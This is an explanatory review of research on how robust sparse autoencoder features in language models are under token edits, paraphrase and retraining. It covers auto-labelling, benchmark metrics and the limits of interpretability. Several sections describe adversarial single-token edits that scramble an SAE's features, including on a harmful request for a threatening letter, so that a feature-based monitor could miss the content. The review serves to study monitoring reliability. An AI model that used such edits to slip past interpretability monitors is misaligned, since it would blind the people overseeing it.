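# Robustness of sparse autoencoder features: whether concept representations survive perturbation

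## What a sparse autoencoder reports, and when the report is an illusion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of active features. Another language model usually then labels each feature in plain words, such as "harmful requests". An auditor who wants to know what the larger model is processing can read these labels instead of the raw activations. This works only if a feature keeps tracking its concept under small changes, such as a reworded request, a compressed model, or a separately trained autoencoder. Research on the robustness of SAE features measures how often they do this.

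### From hidden state to code

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. Each entry of the vector is called a neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This can work because few properties are present at any one time.

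To undo the mixing, an SAE needs more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. By May 2024, Anthropic had scaled the method to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

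The encoder turns the hidden state h into a code z:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature. Multiplying the row by h and adding that feature's bias gives the feature a score, and the function φ then sets most scores to zero. The features that remain above zero form the active set. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, so ĥ is a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each weighted by its entry in z.

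Training adjusts all these weights to make ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. The usual loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z), where S penalises active features and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and fixed dictionary width, increasing sparsity typically makes reconstruction less accurate.

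Designs differ mainly in φ:

- **ReLU** keeps every positive score. The penalty is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking all of them. An absent concept often gets a score that is low without being negative, and ReLU lets it through.
- **TopK** keeps the k highest scores and zeroes the rest. The active budget k fixes the sparsity directly, so Gao and colleagues could drop the penalty.
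- **JumpReLU** gives feature i a learned threshold θ_i, keeps the score unchanged if it exceeds θ_i, and otherwise outputs zero. The penalty counts active features (the L0 norm).

A toy case with two neurons and four features illustrates the rules. Let h = (2, 0.5). The encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Every feature has an encoder bias of −1, and there is no decoder bias. Feature 3 then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.6, and the four scores are 1, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.3.

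| Rule | Code z | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0, 0.6, 0.3) | (1.60, 0.30) | 0.20 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (1, 0, 0.6, 0) | (1.36, 0.48) | 0.41 |
| JumpReLU, every θ = 0.7 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.25 |

With fewer active features, the error is larger. If the hidden state moves slightly, to (2.4, 0.2), the scores become 1.4, −0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. Feature 3's score is unchanged, but TopK switches it off because feature 4 now scores higher and only two features can be active. The distance between an active feature's score and the cutoff is its active margin. Under JumpReLU, one feature's score does not affect whether another is active. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with k = 64, then switched to a JumpReLU rule with one shared threshold before fitting classifiers to the features,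 in order to compute each feature separately.

Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature represents a concept or responds alike to two texts with the same meaning. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE is informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one feature active at a time could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly, yet its users would learn nothing from it.

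### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features identified only by number, and there are too many to label by hand, so language models do it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. A scorer model then used the description to classify new text as activating or non-activating, and its accuracy served as the label's score.

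A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the top-activating ones, they got specific labels that fitted those examples but missed the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling evenly across activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. The corpus also matters. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the web sample, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

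A label based on a feature's top examples can be misleading because the feature may also fire on plenty of unrelated text. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the Claude 3 Sonnet work, points out that most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature have no connection with the bridge. Sampling more of the weaker activations would expose this error.

The opposite error, in which a feature fails to fire when its concept is present, is harder to see because a list of activating examples includes only cases where the feature fired. Such a list allows an estimate of how likely the concept is when the feature fires, but monitoring depends on how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 harmful requests and a feature fires on 40 of them and on nothing else. Every activating example is a harmful request, so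 the label "harmful requests" looks flawless, yet the feature misses 96% of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) makes the general point that activating examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do. It illustrates this with a feature whose examples are about a watermelon retailing for $600 and a pregnant woman craving watermelon. The only way to learn whether the feature also fires on a sorbet recipe containing watermelon is to test it on the recipe.

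Automated scoring catches overly broad labels less often than one would expect. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a label covering every "stop" received a high score. Adding random text as a control helps little, since random text rarely contains the other uses of "stop" that would show the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

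### Where the term "interpretability illusion" comes from

Researchers had seen a version of this problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 showed a different pattern in each dataset, and each pattern was clear enough to support a confident label on its own. In questions from Quora, people asked what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences opened with dates and recounted historical events. In novels, characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

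Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they found patterns about as often, in 82% of sets, for random directions in activation space. Across the four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect to three sources. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so a direction's top-activating sentences differ between corpora. Second, nearby sentences in that space resemble one another, so the top-activating sentences look coherent. Third, some annotators saw patterns far more readily than others.

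"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" did find some directions that were consistent across corpora. It tested whether a common token grew steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but of only 1.9% in all four corpora at once. These rates do not carry over to SAE features, which are meant to be cleaner units than BERT's neurons, but researchers also interpret SAE features by reading top examples from a single corpus.

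The phrase soon spread, for instance to simplified versions of models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). Its most disputed use concerns interventions. In activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on one input while replacing part of its hidden activations with values from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail when the replaced part is a single direction.

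Makelov and colleagues' toy network copies its input x through three hidden units holding (x, 0, x), which the output layer combines with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit normally affects the output, because the first has weight 0 and the second is always zero. Suppose x = 1 and we patch in values from x = 5 along the direction midway between the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network stored x along that direction. In fact, the patch took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and added it to the second, which no ordinary input activates. Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier analysis had found nearly irrelevant to the task.

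Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion" altogether. Makelov and colleagues had tested for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that the output layer ignores and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues applied that test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. The patch lost 80% of its effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test also classifies a correct direction as an illusion. They also doubted the GPT-2 result, because the patches there flipped at most 4.2% of predictions to the intended answer, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time.

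The arithmetic favours the reply's position on the test. The narrower warning still holds, that a successful patch alone does not prove a network normally uses the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues never claimed that patching is useless, and they also worked through a case where it found the right direction. The exchange sets a useful standard for SAE research, that any test used to call a feature illusory must pass features known to be sound. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) later extended the concern about misleading interpretations to SAEs whose input someone has deliberately edited.

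### What the standard evaluations test

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to measure whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. The field settled on using several metrics instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics in a suite that has become the default, and applies it to more than 200 SAEs.

| What it measures | Metrics | Procedure |
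|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, at a given sparsity | Loss recovered | Put ĥ in place of h and see how much worse the model predicts the next token |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Have a language model write a label and predict activations from it |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, feature absorption | Classify a known concept from a few features; look for cases where a concept's main feature stays off and another stands in |
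| Disentanglement | RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, unlearning | Edit or delete a few features and check that one concept changes while its neighbours do not |

Loss recovered is the fraction (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction substituted, and H₀ its loss with the hidden state set to zero. Zeroing the hidden state damages predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

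Absorption comes closest to the problem of silent features. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens it should but misses an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features fire on those instead. The absorption metric covers only first-letter tasks.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that nobody should use two of the suite's metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate SAEs. When these metrics are computed by deleting 500 features at a time, their scores fall during training, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. He also trained four similar variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. The most dependable of the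 other three was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five.

Even if these eight metrics were perfectly reliable, they would not test robustness, because none of them compares the code for a sentence with the code for the same sentence after a small change. Several metrics alter the code by deleting features or swapping their values, but they leave the text, the model and the SAE unchanged. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on whether each feature stands for a single concept, because that work assumed coherent, unperturbed inputs.

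Such a change can enter at three places, because z depends on the text, on the weights of the model that turns the text into h, and on the weights of the SAE that turns h into z. Replacing one token or paraphrasing the whole text changes the input. Compressing or fine-tuning the model changes its weights, so the old SAE receives hidden states that were not in its training data. Retraining the SAE from a different random initialization, with the text and model fixed, tests whether the same features reappear.

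## How to tell whether a concept representation has survived a change

Researchers used stability to judge explanations of models before anyone applied it to SAEs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with one of the first formal versions: "similar inputs should lead to similar explanations". Their criterion was meant for attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Their measure is the largest change in the explanation among inputs close to the original, and later versions use the average change instead. The criterion is harder to apply to SAE features because a feature should track what a text means, and there is no reliable way to measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

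### Two ways to fail

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of their paper on adversarial robustness, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) assume a true map f_c from any text x to a vector listing how strongly each concept is present. Nobody can compute f_c, so it serves only as an outside reference for the map researchers can compute, from x to the SAE's code z. Ideally, codes and concept vectors correspond almost one to one, with one concept per feature and only a few features per concept.

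Write d_c for the distance between two concept vectors and d_z for the distance between two codes. The correspondence breaks if there are texts of either of these kinds:

- **Similar concepts, dissimilar codes:** d_c(c₁, c₁′) < ε_c, but d_z(z₁, z₁′) > δ_z.
- **Dissimilar concepts, similar codes:** d_c(c₁, c₂) > δ_c, but d_z(z₁, z₂) < ε_z.

The evaluator chooses the thresholds ε and δ, which define "nearly the same" and "unrelated". A monitor can miss something still in the text when similar concepts get dissimilar codes. If unrelated texts get similar codes, they also get the same labels, which are unlikely to be correct for both.

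Since nobody can search the space of concepts, Li and colleagues search the space of texts. They measure the distance d_x between two texts as the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Two optimisation problems then replace the two failures:

- maximise d_z(z₁, z₁′) over texts x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x
- minimise d_z(z₁, z₂) over texts x₂ with d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ_x

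An SAE is robust to the extent that the correspondence holds under such edits. This approach needs no list of concepts prepared in advance, and it fits a realistic attacker, who can edit a prompt far more easily than a model's activations. It also measures the worst case, so an SAE that is robust to 999 edits out of 1,000 still scores badly if the remaining edit scrambles its code.

### Edit distance as a stand-in for meaning

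The move from concepts to tokens rests on an assumption that f_c is bi-Lipschitz. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂, and for every pair of texts,

L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x′)) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′)

The change in meaning per token edited stays between L₁ and L₂. Li and colleagues justify this by observing that small edits typically shift the overall meaning only slightly and gradually.

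The size of an edit doesn't always match how much it changes the meaning. *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)* (2019) gives the example of "I like music", "I love music" and "I hate music", where each sentence is one word-level edit from the next. Inserting "not" is also one edit, and it reverses a claim. A full paraphrase can replace a dozen tokens without changing the claim.

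These cases are compatible with the assumption, but only if its constants are so far apart that it constrains very little. Suppose that inserting "not", a one-token edit, changes the meaning by 1 unit and that a paraphrase with 12 edits changes it by 0.05. Then L₂ must be at least 1 and L₁ at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, so the constants differ by a factor of at least 240. The assumption would then allow a one-token edit to change the meaning by anything from almost nothing to a complete reversal. Such constants nearly always exist, because texts of limited length form only finitely many pairs. The ratio of d_c to d_x therefore has a smallest and a largest value, which can serve as L₁ and L₂. The assumption rules out only perfect paraphrases, because if d_c is zero, the left-hand inequality requires d_x to be zero as well. The assumption is useful only if L₁ and L₂ are close together, and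 Li and colleagues specify neither.

The word "typically" is also a problem, because the maximisation selects the single-token edit that moves the code most, which is not a typical edit. If the SAE is good, its code should move most when the meaning changes, so the search will tend to find edits that change the meaning.

We can measure directly, without any assumption, that one token changed most of the code. But the claim that the code changed *while the meaning stayed the same* requires the right-hand inequality to hold with a small L₂. In one example from Li and colleagues, replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" leaves only 23.8% of the most active features in place. However, the headline no longer names the company, so some of the features should change. A more convincing example appends the word "MyBatis" to a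 request for a threatening letter, which leaves the original wording intact but reduces the overlap to 20.2%. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's hidden states to check that the edits preserved meaning, though each classifier covered only one broad concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

Taken literally, the minimisation is best solved by a good paraphrase, which has very different tokens but a similar code. A robust SAE should give paraphrases similar codes, yet doing so would count as a failure. The experiments avoid this problem by choosing an unrelated text x₂ beforehand, then editing x₁ slightly and trying to bring its code close to that of x₂. Changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised its overlap with "Legendary double for El Guerrouj", a headline about a runner, from 27.1% to 61.3%. Whether 61.3% counts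 as "similar" depends on the threshold. But no reader would think the two headlines mean similar things, with or without the edit, so this finding barely depends on edit distance and is the better supported of the two.

One possible fix is to weight the edits by meaning. *Semantically-informed distance and similarity measures for paraphrase plagiarism identification* (2018) gives a low weight to replacing "question" with "query", and to deleting very general words such as "of" and "the". This handles paraphrases, but it probably does little for "not", which is also a very general word, so inserting it would add little to the distance.

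The other fix is to drop edit distance and have people judge the pairs. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase 300 English sentences and translate the paraphrases into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers per language then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. Human review gives stronger evidence than edit distance that the meaning stayed the same, but it covers only the pairs in the dataset, not the worst edit an attacker could find.

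### Counting shared features

The distance d_z also needs a definition. Li and colleagues take the k most active features on each text and compute the share that the two texts have in common, the concept overlap ratio:

o = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Here I_k(z) is the set of the k most active features in code z, and d_z is 1 − o. They set k to the number of features active on the target text. For a TopK SAE, that is simply the active budget. Karne instead uses Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features active on both texts by the number active on either:

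J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

When both sets contain k features, each score determines the other. The sets share ok features, so their union has k + k − ok = k(2 − o) members, and therefore

J = o / (2 − o)

Multiplying out gives J(2 − o) = o, so 2J = o(1 + J), and

o = 2J / (1 + J)

It can help to count swaps instead, as *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) does for rankings of training data. If L features leave the top k, L others replace them, so the old and new sets share k − L features out of k + L in total. Their Jaccard similarity, (k − L)/(k + L), is lower than the fraction of features that stay, (k − L)/k, because its denominator also includes the L replacements.

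| Features kept, of k = 100 | Features in the union | Overlap ratio | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 130 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 170 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Comparing the two scores without converting them can put results in the wrong order. Li and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the SAE. Karne found an average Jaccard of 0.63 between English sentences and their paraphrases, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.77. The paraphrases therefore did less damage than the synonyms, although their unconverted score is lower. The experiments used different models and SAEs, so the corrected order is still weak evidence about how synonyms and paraphrases compare. Ratios also depend on which score is used. In the El Guerrouj example, overlap rose by a factor of 2.3, while the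 equivalent Jaccard rose by a factor of 2.8.

The conversion between Jaccard score and overlap ratio has two limits. First, the number of active features under JumpReLU varies from text to text. The formula 2J/(1 + J) still gives the number of shared features divided by the average size of the two sets, but this may not match an overlap ratio computed with a fixed k. Second, converting an average gives only an approximation. For example, two pairs with overlaps of 1.0 and 0.4 have an average overlap of 0.70, which converts to a Jaccard score of 0.54, but their actual Jaccard scores of 1.0 and 0.25 average 0.63.

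### What the count leaves out

Neither score depends on how strongly a feature fires. Take a code with activations of 10, 8 and 0.1 on features A, B and C. If C drops out and a new feature D comes in at 0.1, the overlap is 0.67, although almost nothing has happened. If A falls from 10 to 1 instead, the overlap is a perfect 1.0. A score based on size ranks these cases the other way round. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measures the length of the change relative to the length of the original code:

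D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

The swap of C for D gives about 0.01, and the collapse of A gives 0.70.

The same split appears in other kinds of explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studied SHAP, an attribution method whose results vary between runs, and compared the differences with a baseline built from randomised explanations. On a credit dataset, the difference in size exceeded its baseline in roughly 0% of comparisons, while differences in the top three inputs exceeded theirs in 10% to 65%, depending on the sampling method and model. Some of the changes in the top three can come from inputs swapping ranks near the cutoff while the top input stays the same. When an overlap ratio is used to compare SAE features, it counts each such swap as heavily as the loss of the strongest feature.

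Responses of similar size can also involve different features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which features to watch when someone transforms a prompt. Both methods ranked the SAEs and transformations almost identically by average redistribution sensitivity score, which reflects how strongly the chosen features respond (rank correlation 0.986). However, the two sets of chosen features had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.698. The size of the response is enough to tell whether the code reacted, but an auditor reading labels also needs to know which features reacted.

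A raw overlap score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated texts share some features, such as those active on almost everything. Karne measured a baseline Jaccard similarity of 0.13, on average, between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones, compared with 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases. On a scale where unrelated text is 0 and identical codes are 1, the paraphrases score (0.39 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 0.30. So the features carry meaning across languages, but most of the code changed.

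The unrelated texts used to set a floor should share the same surface properties that the main pair shares. Karne's unrelated sentences match the language and script of the text they replace, and its length to within three words. The English paraphrases had no such floor. Karne compared their overlap of 0.63 only with a ceiling of 1.0, reasoning that two texts can't have the same wording and different meanings. That is true, but a pair of unrelated English sentences would still have shown how much overlap comes from both texts being English prose. That overlap would probably exceed 0.13, since such pairs share a language and a script.

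Li and colleagues' floor is low because they kept only unrelated pairs whose overlap started below 0.30 (0.35 for one smaller model). A typical unrelated pair probably shares more. Their strongest results look severe even against this floor. In four printed examples where the search was only for edits that changed the code, the edited text kept 17.6% to 23.8% of the original's top features. The unrelated pairs printed alongside them shared 27.1% to 29.2% before any editing. In these examples, which show effective attacks rather than averages, the edited text shares fewer top features with its original than it might with a text on another subject.

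### One feature or the whole code

An auditor usually cares about one label at a time, so can test a single feature. Li and colleagues use a distance that is 1 if the feature is active on only one of two texts, and 0 otherwise. Feature sensitivity extends this check to many similar texts and measures the probability that the feature stays active. When the model's weights change, researchers can instead correlate the feature's activations before and after the change.

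A score computed over the whole code can show a large change even when the features of interest remain stable. In the synonym experiment, about 30% of the top features changed in each of five SAEs, yet none of the individually tested features switched on or off. The tested features were among the most or least active on each input, which suggests that the changes came mainly from features in between, closer to the cutoff.

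A whole-code score can also stay high when a crucial feature switches on or off. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote sentence pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not". They ranked SAE features by how much more active each was at the verb in the negated version. In each of three models, they found a single feature that responds selectively to negation. Adding or subtracting that feature's direction while the model translated a sentence often inserted or removed the negation. If this were the only feature among 50 to change, the overlap would be 0.98, and the two sentences would count as practically the same on a whole-code score.

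A single-feature test can record a loss even though the concept is still in the code, as in absorption, when a feature switches off and a more specific one fires in its place. Neither kind of test measures purity, the degree to which a concept's representation is free of unrelated information. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate metrics for purity.

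### A code must also move

An SAE that returned the same code for every text would be worthless, but it would get the best possible score on the maximisation because no edit could change its output. The second failure in Li and colleagues' definition covers this case, since such a code makes all dissimilar concepts look alike. Any stability figure should therefore be reported with a second figure for edits that ought to change the code.

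Balogh measured both on SAEs with 4,096 features, using 50 sentence pairs for each type of edit and reading the hidden state at the last token. The table gives the average relative movement D for ordinary SAEs.

| Edit | Should the meaning change? | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.073 | 0.342 | 0.379 |
| Typo | No | 0.067 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Synonym | Barely | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
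| Number swap | Yes | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.111 |

Negation moved the sparse code most, as it should. But a typo moved it two to three times as far as a changed number, such as changing 3 doses to 8. (Elsewhere Balogh gives 0.073 for number swaps on Gemma 2, which would widen the gap.) Ranking edits by how far they move the code would therefore place a typo well above a wrong number of doses.

Part of this may come from the language model, whose hidden state at the last token may barely reflect a digit earlier in the sentence. Balogh therefore also divides the relative change in the code by the relative change in the hidden state. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, had proposed the same kind of correction for attribution methods, measuring changes in an explanation relative to changes in the input, the model's internal representation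 or its output.

Balogh tests both requirements at once by comparing how far the code moves under meaning-changing edits and under harmless ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen meaning-changing pair moves the code further than a randomly chosen harmless pair. A constant code scores 0.5, no better than chance, and so does a code that moves equally far for every edit.

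How far a change moves the code is still a poor guide to what a classifier can read from it. Changing the dose number moved the code very little, yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the code, recovered the number with an AUROC of 1.00 on all three models. Negation moved the code most, but on Qwen 2.5 a probe tested on new sentence templates reached only 0.85 from the code, compared with 1.00 from the hidden state. That loss may depend on the test, since the ordinary SAE's code separated negated from affirmative sentences perfectly in a separate Qwen run.

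## Whether the fault lies in the autoencoder, the model or the test

In Li and colleagues' strongest examples, adding or replacing a single token changed most of the top features that an SAE assigned to a text. This has three possible causes. The token may have changed the language model's hidden state so much that even a perfect SAE would assign different features. It may have changed the hidden state only slightly, and the SAE turned that into a large change in features. Or it may have changed what the text means, in which case the features should change and the test is at fault. More than one of these can be true of the same edit.

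The four-feature SAE from the first section shows how an SAE can amplify a small change. In the TopK example, moving the hidden state by 24% of its length replaced one of the two active features and moved the code by 92% of its length, almost four times as much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, argue that real TopK SAEs can lose features in a similar way when a paraphrase leaves the representation largely intact but pushes a feature below the cutoff.

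### What a steady probe shows

Li and colleagues mainly blame the SAE. They conclude that their edits change the SAE's code without much affecting the model's activations, and their main evidence comes from linear probes. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to detect one broad concept. Every probe classified at least 90% of the original texts correctly. They then ran each probe on 600 edited texts and measured how much more often it missed the concept. The table gives the rise in the false-negative rate, in percentage points.

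| Model | Harmful prompt | Business headline | Positive sentiment | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Nine of the twelve increases are below 2 points, and the largest is 27 extra misses in 600 texts. So the hidden state nearly always carries the broad concept even after the edit. If an SAE's "harmful requests" feature does not activate on such a text, the SAE has missed a concept that a simple classifier can find.

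A linear probe's output can stay the same even when the hidden state moves a long way. The probe computes a score w · h + b and compares it with a threshold. If an edit adds a displacement δ to the hidden state, the score changes by w · δ, so any part of δ at right angles to w has no effect. Llama 3 8B has a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, and a displacement in a random direction typically has only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length along any one chosen direction. It would therefore shift the probe's score by about 1/64 as much as a displacement of the same length along w. Adversarial displacements are not random, but the search selected them only for their effect on the SAE's code.

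The false-negative rate is even coarser, because it changes only when a score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0, a harmful prompt whose score falls from 5 to 1 does not affect the rate.

Li and colleagues found that edits chosen only to disrupt the autoencoder's code worked better in deeper layers. They suspect the cause is in the model's hidden state, where small changes to the input can produce disproportionate changes in activations. That may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the edits barely affected the activations.

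Getting the same output from a broad probe also doesn't show that a text has kept its meaning. When "Federated sales decline in August" becomes "Federated defenses decline in August", a probe for business news could give the same answer for both headlines, although they report different things. In all three models, the false-negative rate rose most for sentiment, where one word can determine whether a short sentence is positive. Some of the texts counted as new false negatives may no longer be positive, in which case the probe classified them correctly.

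As a second check, Li and colleagues had the models complete a sentence describing what each text was about, then compared the completions for original and edited texts by hand. The adversarial token rarely appeared in them. This suggests that the models still captured the gist of the edited texts, but a model can represent a stray word in its hidden state and still leave it out of a one-line summary.

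### What synonyms leave alone

The other control uses no adversarial search. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. These substitutions left 66% to 73% of the top features in place, depending on the SAE, and switched none of the individually tested features on or off.

The half of that null result about switching features on deserves less weight than the other half. To test switching on, they chose the features with the lowest activation on the text. When Li and colleagues searched for adversarial tokens that would switch such features on, they consistently failed too, probably because many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. Synonyms were therefore very unlikely to succeed, so this half provides almost no evidence about their effect.

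To test switching off, they chose the features with the highest activation. In the TopK SAE for Llama 3 8B, about a third of the active features dropped out after a synonym replacement, but none of the tested features did. If strong and weak features were equally likely to drop out, about a third of the tested features would have done so too, so ordinary edits must mostly disturb the weaker features. Huang and colleagues measured this directly and found that the features closest to the cutoff dropped out most often under paraphrase. The inference is weaker for the JumpReLU SAEs used with the Gemma models, where a feature can fall out of the k most active without switching off.

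Synonyms also give a baseline for the adversarial results. If an adversarial token leaves 25% of the top features in place, about 30 points of the 75-point loss would have occurred with an ordinary synonym, so the full loss overstates what an attacker can do.

We still can't locate the fault from the control, because a synonym is a different token and so moves the hidden state by some amount itself. A synonym may also change a sentence's tone or associations, and some features may specifically track those.

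### Three controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest missing control is to measure how far the hidden state moves. If an edit moves it by 2% of its length and replaces most of the active set, the SAE is amplifying a small change. If the hidden state moves as far as it would for an unrelated text, the SAE is passing on a change that the model made. Li and colleagues report how far the code moved, but not how far the hidden state did. Balogh supplies this control for ordinary edits, such as typos and negations, by dividing the relative change in the code by the relative change in the hidden state, but the question remains open for adversarial edits.

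Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared hidden states with SAE features using words from psychology studies in which people had rated how typical each item is of its category, for example how good an example of a bird a penguin is. For each pair of words, they measured the cosine similarity of the hidden states and the Jaccard overlap of the active SAE features. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a small model.

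Feature overlap was essentially uncorrelated with human typicality ratings, but it tracked hidden-state similarity more closely. This suggests that much of the mismatch between the SAE features and human judgement is already present in the hidden states. The SAE probably adds some distortion of its own, because the two similarity measures did not agree perfectly and feature overlap was slightly worse than hidden-state similarity at recovering the human categories.

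Bolik and colleagues also tested the effect of adding adjectives to a phrase. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain active on that word in "yellow shovel", perhaps with some new ones for the colour. They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and found a substantial mismatch between how much the concept changes for a person and how much the set of active features changes. In a toy model with known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the old features active when a second one appeared. This suggests that the loss of old features isn't inevitable in SAEs. TopK SAEs are an exception because they limit the number of active features, so once that limit is reached, a new feature must replace an old one.

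Their method of examining a lost feature, which is to look at its score before the activation rule sets it to zero, could also be useful in adversarial tests. A score near zero means that the hidden state is only weakly aligned with the feature, while a strongly negative score suggests that something has suppressed the feature. If an adversarial token leaves a feature's score just below the cutoff, the SAE's selection rule is a large part of the problem, whereas a strongly negative score would suggest that the problem is in the hidden state.

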